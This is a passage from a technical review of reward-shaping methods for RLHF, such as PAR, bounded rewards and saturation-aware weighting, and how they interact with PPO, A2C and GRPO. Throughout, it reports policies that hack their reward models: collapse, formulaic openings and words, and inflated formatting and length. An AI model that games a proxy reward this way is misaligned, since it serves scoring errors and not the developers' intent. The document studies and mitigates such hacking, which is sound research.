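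They compared this with weighted sums of raw scores, trying nine weights and reporting the best. A response won if T5-XXL scored it above the SFT model's median on both properties. The LSC policies won more often, and their lead grew at large KL distances, where the raw-score policies got worse. The raw-score policies reached very high harmlessness scores even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. They kept their helpfulness scores up by exploiting the helpfulness reward model more than policies trained on helpfulness alone did.

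LSC also did better in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 responses per prompt. Flattening a single reward doesn't change which response best-of-n selects, so the gain must come from how the two shaped rewards combine. The selected responses had more similar scores on the two properties.

The test favours LSC in one respect, because a response must be good on both properties to win, and LSC trains for this directly while a weighted sum does not. In best-of-n, LSC's reference values are the same medians that define a win, though the scores come from T5-XXL rather than the training reward model. A developer willing to trade some harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness would see a smaller advantage from LSC.

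### Setting the bend from real examples

The log-sigmoid bends over a fixed range of scores, roughly two points on either side of the reference. Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, make that range adjustable. They train image and video generators, using reward models that score how strongly an output shows one attribute, such as the look of an oil painting. If R is that score, their shaped reward is equivalent to

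B(R) = η · log σ((R − T)/η).

Here T is the target score and η sets the width of the bend. With η = 1, this is the log-sigmoid with T as the reference reward. As η shrinks, the curve approaches min(R − T, 0), which stops rising once R reaches T.

Far below T, the slope stays close to 1 for any η, so a developer could test gentle and sharp bends without changing the effective KL penalty on low-scoring responses. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, a steeper sigmoid changed both the bend and the slope at the starting point.

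Weng and colleagues set T and η using the scores of real images or videos that show the attribute. T is the 75th percentile of those scores, and η is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The reward then flattens over the range of scores that real good examples get, which is one way to decide how fast it should flatten.

They tested the curve by training Wan2.1, a video model with 14 billion parameters, to produce Japanese-style animation. The training method, VADER, passes the reward's gradient back through the generator. A separate network measured the style on 200 prompts. VBench and VideoScore2 are automatic measures of video quality, and each figure averages three of their components.

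| Training reward | Style (percentile) | VBench | VideoScore2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.3 | 0.617 | 3.88 |
| Raw score | 69.5 | 0.577 | 3.91 |
| Bounded reward | 68.7 | 0.589 | 4.00 |

Compared with training on raw scores, the bounded reward lowered the style score by 0.8 points and recovered about a quarter of the VBench score that raw-score training had lost. Since the style was also slightly weaker, some of the recovery may have occurred because the model moved less far from its starting point. A comparison at equal style strength would show whether the curve itself helped. Weng and colleagues plot quality during training for two image styles. Quality falls late in the runs on raw scores but not in those with the bounded reward.

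Their analysis of GRPO bears more directly on RLHF. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can undo the flattening. For example, five responses with centred scores of 6.0, 6.1, 6.2, 6.3 and 6.4 get rewards within 0.001 of each other, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages between −1.48 and 1.34. The raw scores, which have no upper limit, would give advantages between −1.41 and 1.41, so the policy is updated almost as strongly with the sigmoid as without it. The shape of the curve matters only when the scores in a group are spread widely enough for the slope to change between them.

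Weng and colleagues therefore divide by a fixed number estimated at the start of each stage of training. On the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, their variant scored 71.7 on the style measure, compared with 67.2 for GRPO on raw scores. But the variant also raised T in stages and rebalanced the updates across the steps of video generation, so the fixed scale may explain little of the gain.

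RLHF could use the curve almost unchanged, but T would have to be chosen differently. Weng and colleagues train their reward models on single labelled examples, so a given score means the same thing for every image. A reward model trained on comparisons has a different offset for each prompt, which a developer would have to remove first. T and η could then be set from the centred scores of responses that annotators preferred. Weng and colleagues did not train any language models, and they used neural networks rather than people to judge their results.

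### Weighting rewards by the room left to improve

A sum of log-sigmoids reduces the incentive to raise a reward further separately for each response. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead reduce a reward's weight across all responses as its average approaches the maximum. They train models to solve problems, using rule-based rewards between 0 and 1, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short response.

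Their starting point is GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each reward within its group before adding them up. This can exaggerate trivial differences. If four responses get length rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, the last one gets a standardised score of −1.73, exactly as if its reward had been 0. Wang, Chen and colleagues therefore give reward k a weight of

w_k · (1 − s_k)^γ,

where w_k is its ordinary weight and s_k is its average over the batch, as a fraction of its range. The exponent γ, which has nothing to do with PPO's discount, controls how quickly the weight falls. If correctness averages 0.5 and length 0.95, then γ = 0.75 turns equal weights into 0.59 and 0.11.

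The change can reverse whether training encourages a response. Consider a short but wrong response that is 1.5 standard deviations above its group on length and 0.5 below on correctness. With equal weights its total is +1, so GDPO makes it more likely. Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that the sign flips at

γ* = ln χ / ln(b₂/b₁),

where χ is the ratio of the weighted advantage to the weighted disadvantage, here 3, and b₁ and b₂ are the room left on length and correctness, here 0.05 and 0.5. This gives γ* = 0.48, so at γ = 0.75 training makes the response less likely.

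They varied the exponent with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, using three training runs per setting.

| γ | Correctness reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (GDPO) | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.986 |
| 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.966 |
| 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.899 |

A higher exponent made answers more accurate but longer. On four mathematics benchmarks, γ = 0.75 averaged 49.9 per cent accuracy with 856 tokens per answer, compared with 42.6 per cent and 487 tokens for GDPO. Much of that gain may come from allowing longer answers. SAW, which weights rewards by how much they vary, reached 47.4 per cent with answers of almost the same length (855 tokens). The remaining 2.5-point lead is not much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, about 2 points for both methods.

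With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 26.4 per cent at γ = 0 to 28.0 at γ = 0.5, then fell to 27.6 at γ = 1. Each figure comes from a single run. The best exponent evidently depends on the model and the rewards, and these results don't establish it precisely.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained the 3B model with about 30 per cent of the length rewards wrongly set to zero. These false zeros make the policy appear to meet the length target less well than it does, so saturation-aware weighting gives length more weight. Even so, correctness fell by only 2.1 to 2.7 points with saturation-aware weights, against 5.9 with GDPO, again in single runs. However, the errors were random, and a policy cannot learn to exploit random errors as it can a reward model's systematic errors.

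Saturation-aware weighting does not defend against hacking a single reward model, because the reward's weight cancels when the algorithm normalises the advantages, leaving essentially ordinary GRPO. With several reward models, each score would need a fixed range, which a sigmoid of the centred score could provide. Then s_k would be the average probability of beating the reference.

Weighting objectives by their batch averages could still be dangerous for a property such as harmlessness. If harmlessness averages 0.98 and helpfulness 0.5, setting γ = 0.75 reduces their weights to 0.05 and 0.59, so a rare harmful response receives little correction. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a satisfied objective stays satisfied. Under a sum of log-sigmoids, a harmful response stays on the steep part of the harmlessness curve, however well the rest of the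 batch scores.

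## How the effect depends on the training algorithm and the base model

Fu and colleagues found that Preference as Reward (PAR), the sigmoid of the centred score, did best of the methods they compared on Gemma2-2B with PPO. When they tried other base models and algorithms, PAR prevented complete breakdowns in some combinations and made little or no difference in others.

### Results for four models and three algorithms

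These wider tests used about 43,000 prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and four base models: Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B-Base. The algorithms were PPO, GRPO and Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C). A2C trains a critic as PPO does, but without PPO's limits on how far one update can change the policy's probabilities and the critic's predictions. To save computing time, Fu and colleagues compared PAR only with the unshaped reward. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged each policy's answers to 256 test prompts against the SFT model's. A step in the table is one training prompt.

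| Algorithm | Base model | Unshaped reward | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Gemma2-2B | Hacking after about 10,000 steps, win rate declines gradually | Win rate rises steadily |
| PPO | Gemma2-9B | Hacking from 1,500 steps, collapse after 2,600, win rate falls to zero | Stable |
| PPO | Llama3.1-8B | Hacking from about 1,600 steps, then collapse | Win rate stays above 60% |
| PPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | Gradual improvement | Gradual improvement |
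| A2C | Gemma2-2B | Hacking from 15,000 steps, collapse from 17,000, win rate ends at 40% | Win rate about 74% |
| A2C | Gemma2-9B | Collapse from 3,400 steps, win rate falls from about 50% to zero | No collapse, modest improvement |
| A2C | Llama3.1-8B | Stable | Stable |
| A2C | Qwen3-4B-Base | Stable, little improvement | Stable, little improvement |
| GRPO | Gemma2-2B | Stable, mild hacking late on | Stable, mild hacking late on |
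| GRPO | Gemma2-9B | Mild hacking from 3,400 steps | Mild hacking from 3,400 steps |
| GRPO | Llama3.1-8B | Hacking from 1,700 steps, win rate falls from 68% to 52% | Milder hacking, win rate ends near 62% |
| GRPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | Win rate about 84% | Win rate about 81% |

Collapse differs from reward hacking in that training itself breaks down and the proxy reward falls too. With A2C on Gemma2-2B, for example, the unshaped proxy reward first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which is reward hacking. Training then collapsed, and the proxy reward dropped to about 1.7 over the next 4,000 steps.

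PAR prevented all four collapses, but its other effects were smaller. With 256 test prompts, the standard error of a difference between two win rates is about 3 to 4 percentage points, so the 3-point deficit on Qwen with GRPO could easily be chance. The 10-point gain on Llama with GRPO is less likely to be chance, but Fu and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how much such results vary. The unshaped Llama policy also had a win rate of 68 per cent before its decline, so stopping that run at the right moment would have given a better result than training with PAR to the end, which gave 62 per cent.

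### Does the critic cause the failures?

Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps mainly by keeping the critic stable. On this view, when rewards are very large, the critic's errors lead to extreme advantages and overly large updates. If so, shaping should help PPO and A2C more than GRPO, which has no critic.

The collapses fit this prediction, as does the steadier critic loss under PAR. All four collapses occurred among the eight unshaped runs with a critic, and none among the four GRPO runs. This pattern is weak evidence by itself, because four collapses placed at random among the twelve runs would all fall in those eight about 14 per cent of the time.

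Comparing the algorithms is difficult because Fu and colleagues used different learning rates for them. On Llama, the policy's learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁶ with GRPO, ten times that of PPO and twenty times that of A2C. This difference may explain why the GRPO policy hacked its reward while the A2C policy stayed stable. The comparison is fairer on Gemma2-9B, where PPO and GRPO both used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ for a tenth of a pass through the data. PPO collapsed, while GRPO showed only mild hacking. However, GRPO learned from five responses per prompt, which makes its updates less noisy.

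The Llama result with GRPO shows that reward hacking doesn't require a critic. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained using GRPO and an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model. Llama's results peaked before the third epoch and then got worse.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a much bigger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for 200 steps without a critic, once to reply as a counsellor and once to write stories. In both tasks the reward model's score kept rising, while the score on an outside benchmark improved and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories. By the end, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained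 the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The critic hypothesis therefore explains collapse better than it explains hacking. A policy can exploit a reward model's errors under any training algorithm. An unstable critic could turn a gradual decline into a breakdown, and a bounded reward could prevent that breakdown without removing much of the incentive to hack.

### How GRPO undoes the flattening

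GRPO could also weaken shaping because, as Weng and colleagues point out, dividing by the group's standard deviation can undo the flattening. Suppose a group consists of two responses with centred scores of 4 and 5. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.011, but it shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages are −1 and +1 with or without the sigmoid.

A strictly increasing shaping function also leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged when a group contains only two different scores. Its effect on two scores is equivalent to a shift and a positive rescaling, and GRPO removes both. This matters when hacks are rare and the policy already writes good responses. If four responses in a group of five score 2 and the fifth is a hack scoring 8, the hack gets an advantage of +2 and each good response gets −0.5, with or without the sigmoid.

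The curve changes the advantages only if a group contains at least three different scores. The table shows a group with one ordinary, one good and one hacked response.

| Response | Centred score | Advantage, raw score | Advantage, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | −0.98 | −1.38 |
| Good | 2 | −0.39 | +0.41 |
| Hacked | 8 | +1.37 | +0.97 |

With raw scores, the hack raises the group's average so much that GRPO makes the good response less likely, whereas with the sigmoid GRPO makes it more likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that changes in the sign of the advantage matter most, because the sign determines whether training encourages a response. They assume that hacking often arises when the reward model gets this sign wrong. In the example, the sigmoid corrects the sign for the good response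 but not for the hack. No strictly increasing function could correct the hack's sign, because the hack would still have the highest score in its group and therefore a positive advantage.

Late in training, most groups probably contain only similar, high scores, so GRPO undoes nearly all of the flattening. This is consistent with the Llama result, where PAR made the hacking milder but did not stop it.

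Even without reward shaping, dividing by a small standard deviation can make the policy learn from features that have little to do with quality. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this in image generation, where GRPO turns tiny score differences into large advantages when all the images in a group get similar scores. A sigmoid does not make this much worse, because it compresses small scoring errors and the differences between scores by about the same factor.

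### PPO's normalisation and the KL penalty

Fu and colleagues normalise advantages in PPO too, but over a whole batch. If the batch contains several prompts, they share one divisor, so a prompt with saturated rewards has less influence than the others.

Suppose a batch has two prompts with two responses each. The responses score 0 and 2 on the first prompt and 6 and 8 on the second. For simplicity, assume the critic predicts each prompt's average reward exactly, each response has a single advantage, and there is no KL penalty.

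| Scores on the prompt | PPO, raw scores | PPO, sigmoid | GRPO, raw scores or sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −1.41 and +1.41 | −1 and +1 |
| 6 and 8 | −1 and +1 | −0.008 and +0.008 | −1 and +1 |

With PPO and the sigmoid, the policy learns almost entirely from the prompt where it still has room to improve, whereas with GRPO it learns equally from both. This difference depends on the batch containing a mixture of prompts. If every prompt in the batch had responses scoring 6 and 8, dividing by the batch's standard deviation would bring PPO's advantages back to −1 and +1.

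Normalising advantages within each batch also weakens one step of the critic hypothesis. If all rewards were multiplied by ten and the critic's predictions grew in proportion, PPO's normalised advantages would not get larger. Large rewards can therefore destabilise PPO mainly by making the critic less accurate relative to the differences it has to detect. A2C does not normalise its advantages, so large rewards can also enlarge its updates directly. An optimiser such as Adam would cancel part of that effect because it rescales every update.

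The algorithms also differ in where they apply the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues follow the usual practice of subtracting it from the reward in PPO and A2C and adding it to the loss in GRPO.

Suppose that, of the two earlier responses scoring 4 and 5, the one scoring 5 has a log-probability ratio to the reference model that is 10 higher. With a KL coefficient of 0.005, PPO subtracts an extra 0.05 from its reward. Under raw scores, its reward after the penalty is still 0.95 higher than the other's. Under the sigmoid, its reward is only 0.011 higher before the penalty and 0.039 lower after it, so PPO favours the response scoring 4. Normalising the advantages afterwards scales the reward and the penalty together, so it cannot reverse this preference.

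In GRPO, the response scoring 5 has an advantage of +1 and the other −1 with or without the sigmoid, and the penalty in the loss is also unchanged, so the sigmoid doesn't affect the balance between advantage and penalty. In PPO it has a large effect. Around a centred score of 4, a KL coefficient of 0.005 on the shaped reward restrains the policy about as much as 0.28 would on raw scores. PAR may therefore help PPO and A2C partly by strengthening their KL penalty as scores rise, which doesn't involve the critic.

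These explanations are hard to separate in Fu and colleagues' results, because switching from PPO to GRPO removes the critic, changes the normalisation and moves the penalty at once. Dr.GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation, could help separate them. Without that division, the responses scoring 4 and 5 get advantages of about −0.006 and +0.006 with the sigmoid, compared with −0.5 and +0.5 with raw scores. If PAR worked as well with Dr.GRPO as it does with PPO, a more stable critic could not be the main reason for its success.

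Baldo and colleagues also dropped the division, and their policies still hacked the reward, so dropping it is not a defence by itself. Ono and colleagues use Dr.GRPO as the starting point for a method that reduces hacking. Neither group tested dropping the division with PAR.

### Why Qwen did not collapse

The base model mattered at least as much as the algorithm. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no sustained hacking under any algorithm. Under PPO, Llama and Qwen had the same learning rates and training lengths, yet the Llama run without reward shaping collapsed, so a lower learning rate cannot explain Qwen's result.

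Fu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-4B-Base had already gone through reasoning training like that of DeepSeek's R1, and that this made it less sensitive to how the reward was shaped. They did not test this, and it is doubtful because R1-style reinforcement learning is a form of post-training, and "Base" in a model's name normally means the model has not been post-trained.

The reward model is another possible explanation. Fu and colleagues built each reward model from the same base model as the policy, and started each critic from that reward model. Replacing Llama with Qwen therefore changed the policy, the reward model and the critic together. Qwen's reward model may have had fewer errors that a policy could learn to exploit in about 4,300 prompts. Training several base models against the same reward model would show whether the policy's base model affects the result.

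Longer training might also have changed the result. Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model from the same family, and it did hack its reward. That model had already received post-training, and each of their runs used about 102,000 responses, nearly five times as many as Fu and colleagues' GRPO run on Qwen.

### Comparison with DPO

Fu and colleagues also trained each base model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues that needs no separate reward model and so has no reward to shape. For a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, DPO minimises

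−log σ(β_DPO · m),

where m measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The log-sigmoid flattens at high values, so a pair that the policy already separates well has little further influence.

On Gemma2-2B, PPO with PAR beat DPO, and both GRPO runs finished slightly ahead of DPO. On Qwen, GRPO reached a final win rate of 81 to 84 per cent, compared with about 77 for DPO. DPO beat both GRPO runs on Gemma2-9B and on Llama, where it reached about 74 per cent. A developer using GRPO on Llama with unshaped rewards would have gained 10 points by adding PAR and 22 by switching to DPO.

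The comparison on Llama is less one-sided in the experiments of Umer and colleagues. After three epochs, GRPO's performance had already fallen from its peak, but its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, was 41.9 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for DPO. On MT-Bench, DPO scored 7.90 and GRPO 7.69.

DPO also takes less compute, because it doesn't have to generate responses during training. Fu and colleagues' experiments suit DPO well, since the test prompts come from the same dataset as the comparisons it was trained on. They acknowledge that they tested only on dialogue data of this kind. Even so, a developer with a good set of comparisons should try DPO before shaping a reward for PPO.

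### Checking the judge against people

All these win rates depend on GPT-5-nano's judgement. To check it, Fu and colleagues took 200 comparisons from different stages of a PPO run with PAR on Gemma2-2B, each between the policy's response and the SFT model's. Two of them independently labelled all 200.

| Judge | Policy win rate | Agreement with the other annotator | Agreement with GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
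| Annotator 1 | 70.0% | 78.0% | 75.5% |
| Annotator 2 | 71.5% | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% | – | – |

Some of this agreement is due to chance, because two judges who each prefer the policy about 70 per cent of the time will often agree anyway. Cohen's κ corrects for this, and is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.527 between the two annotators and 0.451 between each annotator and GPT-5-nano, so the model agreed with them somewhat less than they agreed with each other. The overall win rate it gave the policy was still close to theirs.

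The check supports GPT-5-nano as a judge of PAR's responses, but it does not compare PAR with unshaped training, because all 200 comparisons came from the PAR run. A judge is most likely to go wrong on hacked responses, since a fluent answer that misses the question might score well with the judge model as well as the reward model. This probably does not affect a win rate of zero, but a difference of a few points could reflect the judge's bias. The annotators were authors with an interest in the result, and Fu and colleagues do not say whether the annotators could see which response came from the policy.

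### Independent tests

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a test of PAR with PPO or A2C, where Fu and colleagues found its largest benefits. One independent comparison, in *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026), uses GRPO. Zhou, Ling and colleagues compared PAR and other methods with their own, which replaces responses that seem to pull training in an unusual direction. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on dialogue (HH-RLHF) and on mathematics. A language model, Qwen-MAX, scored the dialogue responses from 0 to 1.

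| Task and model | GRPO, unshaped | GRPO with PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, 1.7B | 0.8354 | 0.8491 |
| Dialogue, 4B | 0.8672 | 0.8761 |
| Mathematics, 1.7B | 39.81% | 39.33% |
| Mathematics, 4B | 54.78% | 54.97% |

The mathematics results provide almost no evidence about PAR. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so each group contains at most two different rewards. If all responses to a prompt share the same references, GRPO computes identical advantages with and without PAR. The differences of 0.5 and 0.2 points, which go in opposite directions, must then come from random variation between runs.

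PAR scored slightly higher on dialogue at both model sizes, but the sigmoid's shape is unlikely to be the reason. The reward model, ArmoRM, gave average scores of only about 0.05 to 0.08, and the sigmoid is almost perfectly straight over such a small range. For example, in a group with centred scores of 0, 0.03 and 0.1, the middle response gets an advantage of −0.318 with or without the sigmoid. Unless Zhou and colleagues rescaled the scores first, PAR and plain GRPO were nearly the same algorithm in this experiment too, and the small gains may also be random. A fairer test would scale up the scores until differences of one or two points corresponded to real preferences, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes.

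Zhou and colleagues also deliberately corrupted some of the dialogue rewards, giving below-average responses the highest reward in their group and above-average ones the lowest. With 10 per cent of rewards corrupted, the proxy reward on held-out prompts was 0.0814 for PAR and 0.0808 for plain GRPO. The corrupted rewards stayed within the range of their group, so the sigmoid had no extreme scores to limit.

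## What shaping costs, and which errors it cannot repair

A shaping function depends only on the score, so flattening the reward at high scores weakens the incentive for real improvements as much as for hacks. Where the function is steep, it also rewards errors that add only a point or two to the score, and these may be more common than large ones.

### Lost signal at both ends

Suppose one response scores 4 points above the reference and a better one scores 6. If the reward model is right, annotators would prefer the better one 88 per cent of the time. With raw scores and β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response against the weaker one by 7.4. With the sigmoid and β = 0.19, which gives the same boost as raw scores for an improvement from 0 to 2, it multiplies them by only 1.09.

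Flattening high rewards discards more useful information when the reward model is accurate at high scores. Fu and colleagues found that their reward model's predictions became less informative above a preference probability of about 0.8, so they probably lost little, but they did not measure the loss.

When scores are low, the sigmoid may give a mildly rude answer and a dangerous one almost the same reward. If they score −4 and −20, their rewards differ by only 0.018. A critic whose predictions are off by 0.05 has an error larger than this gap, so the gap can easily have no effect on training.

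Flattening also weakens any penalty that a developer subtracts before applying the curve. Fu and colleagues' code lowers the raw score of responses that exceed a maximum length, then shapes the result. If the penalty is 3 points, a response with a centred score of 0 loses 0.453 of shaped reward, while one scoring 8 loses only 0.006. An overlong response that the reward model greatly overrates therefore loses almost nothing. Subtracting the penalty after shaping would fix this, but the penalty would have to be much smaller, since 3 points is three times the sigmoid's range.

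### What the reference costs

Fu and colleagues' PPO implementation samples one response per prompt. With about 33,000 prompts and their default of ten references per prompt, one pass through the data needs 330,000 reference responses, ten times the number sampled from the policy for training. One reference worked about as well as ten in their ablation, so the extra sampling needed is modest. A single reference reduces the 330,000 to 33,000, and with GRPO and five responses per prompt, it adds only a fifth to the number of responses.

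The SFT model may also be a poor reference for the whole dataset. If it is so weak that the policy soon scores 3 points above it on most prompts, the sigmoid's slope falls to 0.045, less than a fifth of its maximum. Using a much stronger model's answers as references causes the same problem at the start of training, because the slope is also 0.045 when the policy scores 3 points below the reference.

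### Retuning the KL coefficient

The sigmoid's slope at the reference is a quarter, so a developer might correct for this by comparing a sigmoid run at β = 0.005 with a raw-score run at β = 0.02. Experiments on changes to reward models suggest this correction may not be enough.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others. They then switched to a reward model that gave more credit for headers, bold text and lists, and continued training at β = 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01. In theory, the eventual increase in formatting at the highest β should have been a quarter of the increase at the lowest. It was just over half. β hardly affected how fast formatting changed over the first 30 steps.

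They suggest that training has an implicit regulariser, which acts like an additional KL coefficient β₀. Their fit gave β₀ = 0.0065, more than the explicit coefficient in two of the three settings. If that value applied here and did not shrink with the reward, the sigmoid at β = 0.005 would match raw scores at

4 × (0.005 + 0.0065) − 0.0065 ≈ 0.04,

twice the simple estimate. The value is uncertain, however. A later experiment gave 0.0029 when the new reward model raised the credit for formatting and 0 when it lowered it.

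Shrinking the reward can also slow learning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that in RLOO, the spread of rewards within a prompt acts as a learning rate. A sigmoid that reduces this spread to a quarter also reduces the early updates to a quarter of their size, whatever the value of β. PPO with normalised advantages mostly avoids this, but it still has the stronger KL penalty.

A fair comparison therefore needs to test each reward function at several values of the coefficient β. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did this for the log-sigmoid, but Fu and colleagues did not do it for PAR. Testing PAR, the unshaped reward and the seven other methods at five values each would take 45 runs. Testing only PAR and the unshaped reward would take ten, and would show whether a higher β gives the same benefit without shaping.

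### A longer plateau, but not a higher peak

Since PAR does little for the best checkpoint, Fu and colleagues see its main advantage in a win rate that stays high for longer.

The value of a long plateau depends on the cost of evaluation. When Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other methods, they tested ten checkpoints for each. Judging 256 test prompts in both orders at each checkpoint takes 5,120 judgements per method, which is affordable with a language model as the judge. Someone with such a judge could train on raw scores and keep the best checkpoint, as long as training does not collapse before the policy has improved. A long plateau is more valuable with human judges, or with a judge that the policy can also fool.

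A long plateau also makes the choice of checkpoint less sensitive to noise. With 256 prompts, a win rate of 65 per cent has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the apparent winner would look about 4.6 points better than it is. The real bias is smaller because checkpoints tested on the same prompts share some of their errors. Choosing a brief peak from a declining run is still riskier than choosing any point on a plateau. A developer should retest the chosen checkpoint on new prompts.

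Short experiments may not show which reward better resists hacking over longer training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked six deliberately edited reward models by how much each widened the gap between the proxy reward and a gold reward from stronger models. The rankings at about step 25 and near step 200 had a correlation of −0.77, so the order had largely reversed. Three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order. Neither result concerns shaping functions, but the advantage of one shaping function over another could also change with longer training, and most of Fu and colleagues' runs on larger models covered only a tenth of the training prompts.

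### Stopping when the reward levels off

Fu and colleagues also suggest stopping training when the reward curve levels off, and evaluating on outside benchmarks less often. In their experiments, the win rate was still high when the curve reached that plateau.

A bounded reward eventually levels off, whatever happens to the quality of the answers. With a sigmoid, if every response scores 4 points above the reference, the average shaped reward is 0.982. If they all move up to 8, it rises by only 0.018, which would be hard to see on a noisy training curve. The plateau shows that most responses are on the flat part of the sigmoid, but not whether the policy has stopped raising its raw score or how it raised it.

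The signal may also come late, because the average shaped reward may not look flat until it is well above 0.8, where Fu and colleagues' reward model became less reliable. On Llama with GRPO, the raw score kept rising under PAR while the win rate fell. A developer watching only the shaped reward could have missed some of the rise in the raw score.

A plateau can also occur because the KL penalty has balanced the reward or because the policy has stopped learning. With A2C, for example, Qwen hardly improved, so a fairly flat curve would not have marked a good place to stop. An average can also combine prompts on which the reward is saturated with others on which the policy has made no progress.

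Training already computes the raw centred score, so the developer can plot it next to the shaped reward with little extra work. If the shaped reward is flat while the raw score is still rising, the developer should run the outside evaluation then. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also recommend tracking the KL divergence from the starting policy and the specific behaviours the developer cares about. With these checks, a plateau in the shaped reward is a reasonable time to evaluate the policy, but it is a poor substitute for the evaluation itself.

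### Errors near the reference score

A strictly increasing function keeps the reward model's ranking, so a worse response that scores higher still gets the higher shaped reward. Flattening works well on a hack with an extreme score, as in the earlier examples, but many errors are much smaller.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured how much their reward model favoured formatting by deleting only the formatting from 18,537 responses. Removing headers, bold text and list markers together lowered the score by 0.485 standard deviations, or about 1.05 points on the raw scale. The responses came from policies that had trained against the reward model for 600 steps, and they averaged about 16 headers or bold elements and as many list markers.

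Suppose formatting is worth the same 1.05 points for a response that scores as well as the reference. Adding it raises the sigmoid reward from 0.5 to 0.74, nearly half the remaining distance to the maximum. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the formatted response against the plain one by 3.5 at β = 0.19, compared with 2.9 for raw scores at β = 1. These values of β are matched so that an improvement from 0 to 2 has the same effect under both rewards. The sigmoid still strengthens the preference for formatting more than raw scores do, because it rises fastest where the error occurs. The same would happen with a reward model that gives flattering answers an extra point.

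Changing the curve cannot solve this in general. Let k be a feature such as length. For one prompt, the covariance between k and the shaped reward is

Cov(k, f(r)) = Cov(E[k | r], f(r)).

If higher-scoring responses are longer on average, the expected length E[k | r] and the shaped reward f(r) both increase with r, so their covariance cannot be negative. At the start of training, average length changes in proportion to this covariance, apart from the effect of the KL penalty, so no increasing function f can make the policy's responses shorter at first. A hard cap can reduce the covariance to zero if every response to a prompt scores above the cap, but the policy then learns nothing else from that prompt.

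Fu and colleagues' results on AlpacaEval are consistent with this. The SFT model's answers had an average length of 899, and the PAR policy's averaged 1,207, about a third longer. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since PAR also had the highest win rate after correcting for length.

A developer can calculate the covariance before training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and used the covariance between each feature and the change in reward to forecast what the policy would learn. The forecast got the direction right for all 20 changes where it was consistent across starting policies, and explained 82 per cent of the standardised change in headers, list markers and length. They applied it to changes in the reward model, but replacing r with f(z) also changes the reward, so the same calculation should give a first indication of what a shaping function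 will encourage.

### Changing the scores themselves

Correcting a wrong ranking requires new information about the responses, and the simplest source is more preference data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced a reward model trained on 3,000 pairs with each of three models trained on 20,000 or 80,000. Each replacement raised the gold reward and narrowed its gap from the proxy reward. Formatting and length still increased with all three, so a better reward model can still reward some of the same features.

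**Evolving penalties.** Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, corrects the score during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's responses, with their scores and labels showing whether training encouraged each one. It looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour, and writes a penalty for a pattern if it finds evidence of it in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new response against the current list of penalties, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the raw score. Dynalize drops a penalty when no response sampled in a step triggers it.

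The penalty can reverse a ranking. If opening with "Okay" raises a reply's score by 0.3, a penalty of 0.5 leaves it 0.2 below an otherwise identical reply. The table gives scores on the outside benchmarks, which use different scales for counselling and stories.

| Task | Training reward | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
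| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

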